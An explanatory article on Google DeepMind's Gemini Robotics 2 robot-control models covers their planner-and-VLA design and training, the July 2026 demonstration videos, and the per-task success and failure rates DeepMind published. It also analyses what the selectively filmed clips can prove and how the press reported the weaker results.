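# Gemini Robotics 2: the dexterity demonstrations and the failure rates Google DeepMind reported

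## What Gemini Robotics 2 is and how it controls a robot

Gemini Robotics 2 is a family of AI models that control robots. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 30 July 2026. Other companies make the robots, which range from a pair of arms to a full humanoid.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a family of three models. The name Gemini Robotics 2 refers both to the family and to one of its members, a vision-language-action model (VLA). This VLA is a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings, and outputs motor commands. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an embodied reasoning (ER) model that does the planning. It monitors the scene, splits a job into steps, calls the VLA to carry them out and checks progress. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware,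 for places where a network connection is slow or missing.

Only the planner, ER 2, is open to the public. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that any developer can use it through Google's programming interface or its AI Studio website, though Google's terms rule out safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport. The two VLAs are available only to selected partners. DeepMind works with more than 100 "trusted testers", according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* web page offers everyone else a waitlist. Outside researchers therefore need DeepMind's consent to test the part of the system that moves the robot's fingers.

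### From instruction to motor command

ER 2 cannot move a robot's joints directly. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and accepts text, images, video and sound but outputs only text. It controls the robot by calling software functions, known as tools, which include the VLA and web search. Developers can replace the VLA with a different one or leave it out. In a demonstration described by Hansen and Xu, ER 2 sent Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack by calling the robot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement.

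Parada's example of an instruction for a humanoid is "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." When both models are used, ER 2 receives the spoken or typed sentence along with live video. It locates the can, bin and shelf, then breaks the job into steps, perhaps starting with "go to the table" and "pick up the watering can". It passes the first step to the VLA in ordinary words. The VLA combines those words with the current camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a set of numbers that specify the next movement. The robot moves a little, the cameras deliver a new image, and the VLA computes the next set. This loop runs until ER 2 judges from the video that the step is done and issues the next one. If the can slips, ER 2 issues the same step again. ER 2 keeps processing while the robot moves, which Hansen and Xu say removes the pauses between steps.

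This explanation applies the general division of labour to the watering can example. Parada does not specify which steps ER 2 issued, or whether it took part at all, and an instruction this short could have gone straight to the VLA. Parada does say that the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in its place.

There may also be a layer of control beneath the VLA. In its model card for the smaller model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind recommends separate low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free motion. Parada does not explain how much of the humanoid's balance comes from the VLA and how much from such a controller.

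The evidence for using two models instead of one comes mainly from tests of the previous generation. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025) reports results on eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase and sorting trash, for two kinds of two-armed robot. The VLA alone reached at most 44 percent on a progress score that gives credit for partly finished work. With ER 1.5 planning for it, the score was often near 80 percent. Replacing ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an off-the-shelf general model, raised the total failure rate from 22 to 44.5 percent. Most of the increase came from bad plans, which rose from 9 to 25.5 percent, while failures by the VLA to carry out a step rose only from 9 to 13 percent.

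So planning matters a great deal in long jobs, but much less in short ones that need fine finger work. Once ER 2 sends the instruction to tie a knot, success depends on how accurately the VLA places the fingertips, which planning can't improve.

### How a VLA learns

A VLA builds on an existing model. Google made the first Gemini Robotics models by fine-tuning (continuing to train) its general model Gemini 2.0 on data from robots, according to *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*. Before this training, a general model can already recognise a watering can in a photograph and connect it with the words of an instruction, but it has no link between the picture and a robot's motors.

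Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is the standard way to supply that link. Many times during a task, the system records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's command. Training then gives the model the images, joint positions and instruction from one of those moments and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its output and the person's command. With enough examples, the model also produces usable commands for scenes that differ somewhat from the recorded ones. The method's weaknesses are that people have to perform the tasks repeatedly on a real robot and that the model learns little about difficult situations its operators never encountered.

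DeepMind collected the robot data for version 1.5 on ALOHA, a two-armed platform designed for teleoperation, a pair of Franka arms, and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. The data covered thousands of tasks. The rest of the training set was text, images and video from the internet. For version 2, Will Knight reported in WIRED that DeepMind used a mix of teleoperation, video examples and simulation. DeepMind has not published the proportions.

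Examples from one robot do not transfer directly to another. A command that closes a gripper does not work on a hand with fingers, and a longer arm needs different joint angles to make the same wrist movement. DeepMind's "motion transfer" training recipe is supposed to overcome this by giving the model a common representation of movement across embodiments (particular robot bodies). Abdolmaleki and colleagues state the recipe's aim but not its steps, so other laboratories cannot reproduce it from the report.

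Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested motion transfer on each of the three robots, using tasks for which the training examples came only from a different robot. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. On ALOHA, which already had a large dataset, adding the other robots' examples helped only a little without motion transfer, and more with it. On the Franka arms, both the extra examples and motion transfer helped. The humanoid had the fewest examples of its own and gained the most from the other robots' examples, but motion transfer added less there. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that a humanoid may differ too much from the other two robots for motion transfer to align them well.

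The humanoid result is the most relevant because version 2's most delicate tasks use a humanoid with five-fingered hands. It is also unclear how much version 2 relies on motion transfer. Parada explicitly claims it for On-Device 2, which developers can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The launch post contains no equally explicit claim about the main VLA.

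The launch post also gives few details about the rest of the VLA's design. Parada does not name the Gemini model on which it builds or give its size, the hours of teleoperation behind it, or the number of commands it outputs per second. Parada also does not say how many training examples came from the tasks on which DeepMind later tested it, which would be the most useful figure for judging the results. The version 1.5 VLA could write itself short notes such as "move the gripper to the left" before acting, and these improved its scores on longer tasks. Parada writes that version 2 lets robots "reason through every movement" but does not describe the mechanism. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had named reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, as a possible route to better dexterity. Parada does not say whether DeepMind used it for version 2.

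Accounts differ on the number of VLAs. Knight described two, which together control the body and the hands or grippers. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which follows DeepMind's own post, a single checkpoint (one saved set of trained network weights) ran every robot in the main tests. Knight may have been counting On-Device 2 as the second. If the single-checkpoint account is right, the same network controlled both hands and grippers, so a weaker model for the hands can't explain any gap between them in DeepMind's results.

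On-Device 2 is an unlikely candidate for that work. Google DeepMind lists robots with many degrees of freedom among the model's known limitations and says that whole-body control, which means controlling the legs, torso, arms and hands together, is outside its scope.

### The robots and their hands

DeepMind's main tests used two robots and three end effectors, the devices at the end of a robot arm that touch objects. Apollo 2 is a humanoid from Apptronik. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) describes it as a platform for collecting data, not the robot Apptronik means to sell. For fine work it used the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can move. For tests of walking, bending and picking things up it used a different five-fingered hand, the Inspire. The other robot, the Franka Duo, has two arms, which DeepMind fitted with parallel grippers from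 Robotiq. Each gripper has two fingers that only open and close in a straight line.

Dexterity is the ability to manipulate objects with precise, coordinated contact, which doesn't require five fingers. Parada counts tight packing with the Franka Duo's grippers as dexterous, alongside tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag with the SharpaWave hand. With a gripper, the VLA has to bring the wrist to the right position and angle and close the gripper at the right time. With the SharpaWave, it also has to coordinate 22 degrees of freedom so that several fingertips press on the object in the right places at the right time. The hand can in principle do things that the gripper cannot, such as turning a small object between the fingertips without letting go, but it can also fail in many more ways. Success rates for the two devices therefore measure somewhat different skills, even where both are called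 dexterity.

### History: the versions before and after

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the first Gemini Robotics model on 12 March 2025 and showed it folding origami and packing a snack into a Ziploc bag. Most of its training data came from ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot with simple grippers. The model did these tasks after post-training, the further training of a general model on examples from a particular robot or task. The technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), describes a stage of "adaptation & specialization" after the general model. DeepMind also made versions for the Franka arms and for Apollo, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues later called these post-trained specialists that could do little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on. DeepMind had therefore shown a robot handling a plastic bag before 2026, but packing a bag with two grippers is a different task from sealing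 one with a five-fingered hand.

Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. Its main advance was that one checkpoint could control ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo without post-training for each robot, although DeepMind did some post-training for the Franka arms before the long tasks described above. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledged that dexterity remained "on par with the previous generation". The model controlled only the upper body of Apollo, the humanoid, for work at a table.

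On 30 July 2026, version 2 extended control to the legs and the rest of the body. DeepMind published its successor on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a VLA with improved dexterity, reliability and safety. By late November, DeepMind had replaced version 2 with version 2.5 on the page for its main VLA (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

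## What the July 2026 videos show

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 with a set of short videos, and much of the press coverage relied on them. WIRED received clips in advance. On 28 July, two days before the release, reporters watched a "pre-taped" recording of a humanoid carrying a watering can, according to The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026).

Google promises that its main video contains "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. If that is right, Google did not speed up the playback and nobody teleoperated the robots. Engadget says it is "fairly skeptical" of such videos and contrasts this with a demonstration of Tesla's Optimus humanoid in which people were controlling the robots. Google's video could still contain cuts,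 because an editor can join separate takes without changing their speed.

It may not cover every clip either. DeepMind also showed six robots running the smaller On-Device 2 model, doing jobs such as shelving books and moving a chess piece. Utomo describes them as working autonomously "at various speeds", which could mean the speed of the playback or of the robots.

### Bags, bulbs and a cassette

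Engadget describes a clip of a robot tying up a trash bag but does not name the robot or its hands. WIRED attributes the task to humanoids, and DeepMind tested it on Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands, so the clip probably shows that combination. The task is difficult because a bag has no fixed shape, its loose ends move whenever the robot touches it, and the robot's own fingers can hide them from the cameras. The robot has to gather the neck of the bag, hold one end while it passes the other around or through, and pull the knot tight without tearing the plastic. A slip halfway through can undo the earlier work. Google promises that its footage, including this clip, is in real time, but Engadget does not mention whether the clip runs uncut from open bag to finished knot.

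The main video also shows a robot screwing in a light bulb. Engadget doesn't name the robot, but WIRED's description and DeepMind's tests suggest it is Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands. The robot must line up the base of the bulb with the socket, catch the first thread without tilting the bulb, and turn it. Because its fingers can turn only so far, it may have to let go, move them back and grip again several times while the bulb stays straight. It must also press hard enough to turn the glass without breaking it, and stop when the bulb is tight.

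Unscrewing is easier because the bulb starts out aligned and the threads guide it until it comes free. Utomo likewise calls unscrewing "loose and forgiving". DeepMind tested unscrewing with the same robot and hands, but it is less clear that a published video shows it. Roth, in *Google DeepMind’s new AI model can control a robot’s entire body*, lists unscrewing among the tasks the five-fingered hands make possible but doesn't describe a clip. A viewer could easily mistake one action for the other in a shot of a few seconds, although the robot's performance on the two differed widely in DeepMind's tests. No reporter states whether any footage of unscrewing is continuous or at normal speed.

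Parada identifies the hardware used to seal a ziplock bag as Apollo 2 and the SharpaWave hand. The robot has to bring two thin plastic ridges together, pinch them at one end and slide the pinch along the whole seam, while the other hand keeps the bag taut. If the ridges separate by a millimetre or so, the bag may look closed but still be open, so a viewer can't fully judge the result by eye. Engadget does not mention this task in its description of the main video. Google's promise therefore may not apply to it, and it is unclear whether DeepMind cut or sped up any footage of it.

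Putting a tape into a boombox is the least documented of these tasks. Only Engadget mentions it, without naming the robot or the end effector. The robot has to turn the cassette the right way round and slide it into a slot barely larger than the cassette, where a small error in angle makes it jam. Unlike a bag, a cassette is rigid, and a parallel gripper can hold it firmly by its flat sides. The task resembles the "precise insertion" that DeepMind tested with the Franka Duo's grippers, so the clip may show that robot, but it could also show a five-fingered hand. The footage should be in real time, since it comes from the main video, but Engadget doesn't say whether it is continuous.

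### Apollo 2 and the watering can

Reporters describe the watering can video in the most detail. Parada recounts Apollo 2's walk from the table to the shelves. The Next Web adds that the robot bent down to place the can, and The Star reports that it avoided obstacles on the way. Roth writes that the robot bent down to pick the can up, which may be a loose description or may refer to a different clip.

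The type of hand is uncertain. Apollo 2 had Inspire hands in DeepMind's tests of whole-body control, but WIRED reports that it used Sharpa hands to tidy shelves in one demonstration. The hand matters less here than for the bags and bulbs, because a watering can is rigid and has a large handle that can be held without much precision. Most of the difficulty is in the legs and torso, so success is good evidence of whole-body control but little evidence of finger dexterity. The robot has to stop where its arm can reach the can, keep its balance as the extra weight shifts, and lower itself to the bottom shelf without knocking the can against the one above.

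topicqueue, in *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips*, calls the run "one continuous behavior". This refers to the control system, which goes from walking to grasping without switching between separate modes. It does not establish that the camera ran without interruption. Engadget counts the watering can among the contents of the main video, so the promise of real-time footage should apply, but none of these reporters describes the run as a single shot.

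### What one success can prove

If Google's description is accurate, each clip shows that the system did the task at least once, in that room and with those objects. A five-fingered hand controlled by a general model is unlikely to tie a knot by luck, because a long series of movements all have to go right.

A clip leaves out the failures, the number of takes, and much of the setup. A light bulb video could begin with the bulb already in the robot's fingers, or with the first thread already caught in the socket, and either would make the task much easier. Between takes, someone presumably has to untie the bag or fetch a new one and put it where the robot can reach it. "Fully autonomous" excludes a person steering the robot during the shot, but not one who arranges the objects or restarts the robot after a failure. DeepMind may have given very little help of this kind, but the videos alone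 can't show how much.

The videos also can't show how well the model would do on a task it wasn't trained on. Engadget reports that DeepMind trained the model specifically for every task in the main video, and WIRED describes the training in similar terms. Google DeepMind advertises on its product page that the model can complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before". That may be true, but if Engadget is right, the main video is not evidence for it.

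The number of takes matters because a company normally publishes the successful ones. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of n takes then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. DeepMind reported success rates of 36 percent for screwing in a bulb and 44 percent for tying a trash bag, which give:

| Number of takes | At least one success, bulb | At least one success, trash bag |
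|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 44% |
| 2 | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 74% | 82% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |

The robot fails at the bulb task 64 percent of the time, so its chance of succeeding at least once in five takes is 1 − 0.64^5, or about 89 percent. A film crew would therefore usually get a usable clip in one session. The chance of filming a success at both the bulb and the bag would be only about 16 percent with one take of each, but about 84 percent with five. The accounts don't include DeepMind's actual number of takes, so five is only an illustration.

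The same arithmetic shows that a selected clip is weak evidence of reliability. A robot that screws in the bulb 90 percent of the time is 2.5 times as likely as this one to succeed on a single take. If the company publishes that take whatever happens, a success is useful evidence about which robot the viewer is watching. If each robot gets five takes and the company publishes a success, the better robot is only about 1.1 times as likely to produce the clip. A viewer who doesn't know how many takes there were can't tell which case applies.

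Real takes are probably not independent. If the lighting or type of bulb alone determined the outcome, so that the robot always succeeded in 36 percent of setups and always failed in the rest, five takes in the same setup would have the same 36 percent chance of producing a success as one take. A crew can raise that chance by moving the bulb or changing the light after each failure until a take succeeds. The film set may also have been easier or harder than the test conditions behind the 36 percent figure.

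The most memorable clips show some of the least reliable skills. The bulb and the trash bag make striking videos partly because they are hard, and in DeepMind's own tests the hands failed at both more often than they succeeded. topicqueue concludes that the hands "are the demo and the grippers are the working system". That is right about these clips but a little harsh on the hands, which did well at unscrewing.

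### How slowly the robots move

DeepMind acknowledges that the robots are slow. Right after describing the watering can run, Parada writes that they "have more to advance in movement speed", and later says the company must improve both speed and precision to reach human-level dexterity. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that the movements are slow and deliberate because the machines have to pause to think through decisions that people make intuitively, according to The Star.

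Rao's explanation is hard to reconcile with Hansen and Xu's claim that ER 2 removes the pauses between steps. The remaining pauses could come from the VLA, or from ER 2 checking the result of a step. Hansen and Xu give tightening a bulb and tying a bag as examples of tasks that ER 2 can verify before it moves on. DeepMind has not published a breakdown of how long each part of the process takes.

The text of the launch post also gives no completion time for any of these tasks. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) repeats the remark about movement speed without adding a figure. Parada's statement that ER 2 can manage sequences "lasting several minutes" is the closest to a duration, but it describes long jobs in general, not the knot or bulb tasks. So there is no published basis for comparing the robot's speed with that of a person, who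 needs a few seconds to tie a bag.

A robot's speed affects how much a success shows about its skill, as well as how useful that success is. A robot that moves slowly gets more camera images for every centimetre its fingers travel, so it has more chances to correct an error before the bulb tilts or the plastic slips. The same model might fail more often at a human pace. humanoid.guide asks whether the control remains reliable outside curated demonstrations at speeds useful for real work. The July videos cannot show whether version 2 meets that standard, though DeepMind later reported a speed gain for version 2.5.

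### Short clips and published failures

When DeepMind showed the first Gemini Robotics model, Hackaday (2025) already asked how "cherry-picked" the examples in its "slick video" were. In 2026 a Reddit commenter quoted by Utomo complained that "sizzle reels with 5 second shots" make robots look far more advanced than they are, and wanted long continuous shots instead. Five seconds is enough to show fingers turning a bulb, but too short to show a pause, a dropped bulb or a second try. Hansen and Xu say the system can retry a failed step without starting the whole job again, so a successful run may contain several failures that a cut would remove.

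Utomo, who builds AI agents for customer support, replies that DeepMind published its failure rates on the same launch page as the videos. Utomo found no other major robotics developer that had done this with absolute figures for each task. Critics then used those figures against DeepMind, and Utomo worries that the next laboratory will respond by publishing only videos. The Next Web also calls DeepMind "unusually frank" about the limits.

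The reply answers the concern about selection well. Someone who knows that the robot screws in a bulb 36 percent of the time will not mistake one good take for a dependable skill. A long, uncut shot wouldn't show the success rate, since it too could be the best of twenty. But the commenter is right to want uncut footage, because a success rate doesn't show how long the robot took or how many times it fumbled before succeeding. The rates also don't cover everything in the videos. DeepMind's whole-body tests measured picking objects up from a table, a shelf and the floor, so the full watering can run, including the walk and the placement in the bin, has no published success rate.

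## The success rates DeepMind published for each task

DeepMind published the results of its own tests on the launch page, next to the videos. It gave eleven success rates, each for one task or type of task. A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task, and a trial is one scored attempt from a set starting position.

| Robot and end effector | Task | Success rate | Failure rate |
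|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% | 8% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% | 56% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% | 60% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% | 64% |
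| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan | 32% | 68% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | Tool kitting | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | Pick and place | 74.2% | 25.8% |

DeepMind published the numbers in chart images, so they aren't in the text of the launch post. humanoid.guide and Utomo each copied out all eleven, and their lists agree. humanoid.guide calls the figures "accuracy", but DeepMind's caption uses "success rate". The difference matters because some robot tests give credit for partly finished work, as the progress score for version 1.5 did. A plain success rate doesn't, so a robot that gathers the neck of the bag and then drops one end scores the same as one that never touches it.

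In a factory, kitting means gathering the parts or tools for a job into one set, so the Franka Duo probably had to put tools into their places in a tray or case. Precise insertion means putting an object into a tight opening. "Dustpan" could mean sweeping dirt into the pan, which takes a brush in the other hand, or only picking the pan up and emptying it. Neither list describes the task further, so it is hard to know what the robot failed to do in 68 percent of the dustpan trials.

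DeepMind wrote in the caption, which Utomo quotes, that the model has a "medium to high success rate" on whole-body and gripper tasks but that multi-finger dexterous manipulation "remains challenging". This is a fair summary of the group averages, which are 63 percent for the whole-body tasks, 81 percent for the gripper tasks and 49 percent for the SharpaWave tasks, but it fits some individual tasks badly. Picking things up from the floor is in the "medium to high" group but has a success rate of only 45.7 percent, less than two points above tying a trash bag. Unscrewing a bulb has the highest score of all eleven tasks, even though it is in the "challenging" group. "Multi-finger" is also a slightly confusing name for the SharpaWave group, because the Inspire hands have five fingers too.

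Utomo puts the average for the five SharpaWave tasks in the "mid-forties" and warns that a single average would hide the differences between them. The exact average is 48.8 percent, but the warning is right, since the robot's score was far from that on three of the five tasks. Without the unscrewing task, the average drops to 38 percent. Averaging only the four best of the eleven results would give a more flattering 84 percent. DeepMind published the separate figures, so readers can compare tasks that use the same robot and hands.

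### Taking a bulb out and putting one in

The two light bulb tasks are the cleanest comparison in the charts, since Apollo 2 used the same SharpaWave hands and network for both. It failed eight times as often at putting a bulb in as at taking one out.

The hands can evidently hold a bulb and turn it. For a rough estimate of how much alignment could matter when screwing one in, suppose that gripping and turning work 92 percent of the time in either direction, and that screwing in also requires the robot to line up the bulb, catch the thread and stop when the bulb is tight. An overall success rate of 36 percent would then mean that the robot gets those extra steps right about 39 percent of the time (0.36 / 0.92). On these assumptions, perfect gripping and turning would raise the overall rate only from 36 to 39 percent. Turning may be harder when screwing in, because a tilted bulb can jam in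 the thread, and then the extra steps would account for somewhat less of the failure.

The two tests must have differed in more than the direction of turning. An unscrewing trial starts with the bulb in the socket, while a screwing-in trial starts with it elsewhere, perhaps in the robot's fingers or on a table. If the robot had to pick the bulb up first, it may have dropped it before reaching the socket in some of the failed trials. Parada also doesn't say what counted as screwed in. Getting a bulb to stay in place after two turns is easier than getting it to light up.

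Changing a light bulb requires both skills. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, which summarises WIRED's article, lists "replacing lightbulbs" among the tasks the robots perform. DeepMind published no success rate for the whole job, but it can be estimated from the rates for the two halves. If success at each half is independent, the robot would manage both in 33 percent of attempts (0.92 × 0.36). Even if they are not independent, the rate must be between 28 and 36 percent, provided the robot gets one try at each half and does as well as it did in the tests. Fetching the new bulb and putting the old one down would lower the rate further.

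The robot's success rates on the other three SharpaWave tasks are close to its rate for screwing in a bulb. It did slightly better with the two kinds of bag, even though they bend and crumple, than with the rigid bulb or the dustpan. These four rates are within 12 points of each other, and chance could account for some of that difference, depending on how many trials DeepMind ran. The 48-point gap between unscrewing and the next best task is much harder to explain by chance.

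How easily the robot can recover from a slip may explain the pattern, since softness doesn't. If the fingers slip during unscrewing, the socket still holds the bulb and the robot can grip it again. But the robot may lose the loop it has just made if they slip during a knot, and a bulb that slips before the thread catches can fall. This is only a guess from five results, and it doesn't explain why the fingers slip.

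### Shelf, table and floor

With the Inspire hands, Apollo 2 picked things up from a shelf in 76.3 percent of trials, from a table in 68.4 percent and from the floor in 45.7 percent. Its failure rate was more than twice as high for the floor as for the shelf.

Closing the hand around an object is presumably much the same in all three places, so most of the drop in success rate probably comes from moving the rest of the body. To reach the floor, a humanoid has to crouch or bend a long way and keep its balance with its arms stretched out, and its arms and knees may block its cameras. If the grasp works as well at the floor as at the shelf, the robot gets the additional movement right about 60 percent of the time (45.7 / 76.3).

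That estimate depends on DeepMind having used similar objects in all three places, which Parada doesn't specify. A thin object lying flat on a hard floor is harder to pick up than a box standing on a shelf, because it is difficult to get the fingers under it. Parada doesn't give the height of the shelf either. If it was at chest height, the robot hardly had to bend, which would explain why it did better there than at the table. If the shelf was low, the result is odd, because the robot did better where it had to bend further.

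The floor result bears on one of DeepMind's main claims for the model. Parada writes that it can enable a humanoid to walk, crouch and stretch "to clean up a cluttered room", and a lot of the clutter in a room is on the floor. A robot that succeeds 45.7 percent of the time and gets one try at each of ten objects on the floor would leave five or six of them there on average. With a second try at each object it missed, it would leave about three, assuming that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first and that the first didn't push the object out of reach.

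The planning model handles retries of this kind. They should help more with a dropped toy than with a trash bag, because the robot can usually pick the toy up again, while a failed knot can leave a tangle. DeepMind may already have allowed several tries within a trial, in which case the 45.7 percent includes them and the robot's chance on a single try is lower.

### Why the grippers' lead over the hands is hard to interpret

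The lowest gripper score, 74.2 percent, is 30 percentage points above the second-best SharpaWave score. Utomo concludes that "more degrees of freedom bought worse outcomes on the fine work". humanoid.guide describes the figures as a snapshot of a "widening gap" between reliable work with grippers and unreliable work with humanlike hands.

The charts don't show whether the gap is widening or whether the degrees of freedom cause it. Measuring a trend requires figures from at least two dates, and DeepMind published them for one model at one time. Isolating the effect of the degrees of freedom would require changing only the hand, but DeepMind changed nearly everything else too. The grippers were on the Franka Duo, whose two arms are attached to a fixed base. The SharpaWave hands were on Apollo 2, a humanoid that stands on two legs, so any sway of its torso also moves the fingertips. DeepMind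 may have kept Apollo 2's body still for the fine tasks, but Parada doesn't mention it.

The two groups also have no tasks in common. Utomo compares the gripper's 89.6 percent on precise insertion with the hand's 40 percent on a ziplock bag, but pushing a rigid part into a hole is very different from sealing a flexible bag. A gripper might do better or worse than 40 percent on the bag. Engadget reports that the original Gemini Robotics system could already close storage bags, presumably with grippers, so the task isn't impossible with two fingers.

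The results also differ in how much they cover. DeepMind labels the gripper results "general pick and place", "diverse tool kitting" and "precise insertion tasks", which sound like averages over several tasks or sets of objects. Each SharpaWave result is for one specific job. If the gripper results are averages, some insertions may fail most of the time while others almost never do, and the chart wouldn't show it. A similar average for the hands would depend heavily on how many easy jobs, like unscrewing, DeepMind included.

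The same checkpoint controlled both the grippers and the hands, but it may not have been trained equally on both. It could have learned from many thousands of examples with a gripper and far fewer with a SharpaWave hand, and that could explain a difference in success rates.

Picking up objects is the closest thing to a shared task. Apollo 2 with its Inspire hands succeeded 68.4 percent of the time from a table and 76.3 percent from a shelf. The Franka Duo's rate for picking things up and placing them was in between, at 74.2 percent. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the objects probably differed and placing adds a step. But it does suggest that a five-fingered hand isn't much of a disadvantage when the robot only has to grab something. The large gap appears in the fine tasks, for which DeepMind didn't publish any gripper results.

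A fairly simple test could compare the two devices directly. DeepMind could mount a SharpaWave hand and a Robotiq gripper in turn on the same Franka arm, train the model on the same number of examples with each, and have it unscrew bulbs, close ziplock bags and insert parts. Until someone does this, the charts support only the conclusion that DeepMind's gripper system is more reliable at the tasks DeepMind gave it than the SharpaWave system is at most of its own. That is enough for a factory manager who needs parts inserted now and doesn't need knots tied, but it doesn't help an engineer choose a device for a robot that has to close bags.

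### What the press reported

Bloomberg's story, which The Star carried on 31 July, gives only one success rate, 92 percent for unscrewing a bulb, and describes the rates for tying a trash bag and sealing a ziplock bag as "relatively low". The story attributes the 92 percent to Google's researchers, and Google was highlighting improvements in dexterity at the time. The charts don't show an older model's results on the same tasks, so readers can't tell from the figure how much dexterity had improved.

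The Next Web had to combine two reports to get three success rates. It credits Bloomberg for the 92 percent on removing a light bulb and the Chosun Daily, a South Korean newspaper, for the 44 percent on the trash bag and the 40 percent on the ziplock bag. It doesn't give the 36 percent for screwing in a bulb, which is the task shown in the video.

The fullest general news account is 观点新媒体's Chinese-language article *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2 实现全身控制拆灯泡成功率92%* (2026). Its headline mentions only the 92 percent success rate for removing a bulb, but the article immediately adds that the rate for installing one was only 36 percent. It then gives a range for the other fine tasks and a rounded figure for the floor.

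| Task | DeepMind's charts | The Star (Bloomberg) | The Next Web | 观点新媒体 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a bulb | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Tie a trash bag | 44% | "relatively low" | 44% | 32–44% |
| Ziplock bag | 40% | "relatively low" | 40% | 32–44% |
| Screw in a bulb | 36% | not given | not given | 36% |
| Dustpan | 32% | not given | not given | 32–44% |
| Pick up from the floor | 45.7% | not given | not given | about 46% |

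None of these outlets hid the shortfall. The Star describes the robots in its headline as "struggling with dexterity", and The Next Web writes that they are "still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks". But without the 36 percent, 92 percent looks like the robot's score for handling light bulbs in general. Without the floor figure, a reader of The Next Web's headline about a humanoid that can "tidy up" has no reason to suspect that the robot leaves more than half of what it tries to pick up from the floor.

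Google DeepMind's product page for version 2 lists "screwing in a light bulb and tying knots" as examples of delicate actions, but gives no success rate for either. The 92 percent success rate its researchers gave reporters was for a different bulb task. Someone who saw both the page and the figure could easily conclude that the robot screws in bulbs 92 percent of the time.

Other coverage focused more on the robots' abilities than their reliability. Engadget called the results in the video "fairly impressive". In WIRED, Parada described the release as "another milestone" on the way to "physical AGI", by which she meant a robot that can do anything a person can. A 36 percent success rate doesn't contradict her claim of progress, but it shows how far the robots are from that goal.

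### The argument over the 36 percent

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed the 36 percent figure that The Next Web left out. Utomo quotes one who took it as a sign that the AI researcher Yann LeCun is right, and that vision-language models and VLAs won't power future robots. Another replied that language models had scored 36 percent on many benchmarks 18 months earlier and now score 100 percent.

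One low score is weak evidence for the first view. The same VLA unscrewed bulbs 92 percent of the time and did precise insertion with grippers almost 90 percent of the time, so whatever went wrong with the bulb doesn't affect everything a VLA does. The cause could be the method, the hand, or a shortage of examples. The reply is incomplete too, because there is no particular reason to expect robots to improve as fast as language models. A developer can run a language model on a benchmark thousands of times overnight, but a robot has to make each attempt in real time with a real bulb, and someone has to reset the scene.

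A third commenter, who claimed to work on these models, complained that the field has few reliable tests. Nearly every system scores about 95 percent on popular benchmarks such as LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and most companies have their own tests. DeepMind's tasks were a good choice in this respect, because scores from 32 to 92 percent leave plenty of room to measure improvement. But DeepMind designed and scored these tests itself, so a rival's score with a different bulb and socket would not be comparable.

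Another commenter dismissed the demonstrations as "glorified pick and place with low success rates on a needlessly complex robot". Utomo finds this harsh but "not unreasonable" given the floor result. The description is unfair to the SharpaWave tasks, since tying a knot is not picking and placing. It is more accurate for the whole-body tests, because all three were about picking things up. Whether the robot is needlessly complex is harder to judge. A robot doesn't need legs to pick something up from a table, but a pair of arms on a fixed base can't walk over to a shelf.

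### Human-level dexterity as a goal

In July, Parada wrote that DeepMind was still working on precision and speed "to achieve human-level dexterity". The Star paraphrased Kanishka Rao as telling reporters that true dexterity remains a distant goal, and 观点新媒体 paraphrased the same remark as a long-term challenge. Neither paraphrase includes a date for reaching that goal or a success rate that would count as reaching it.

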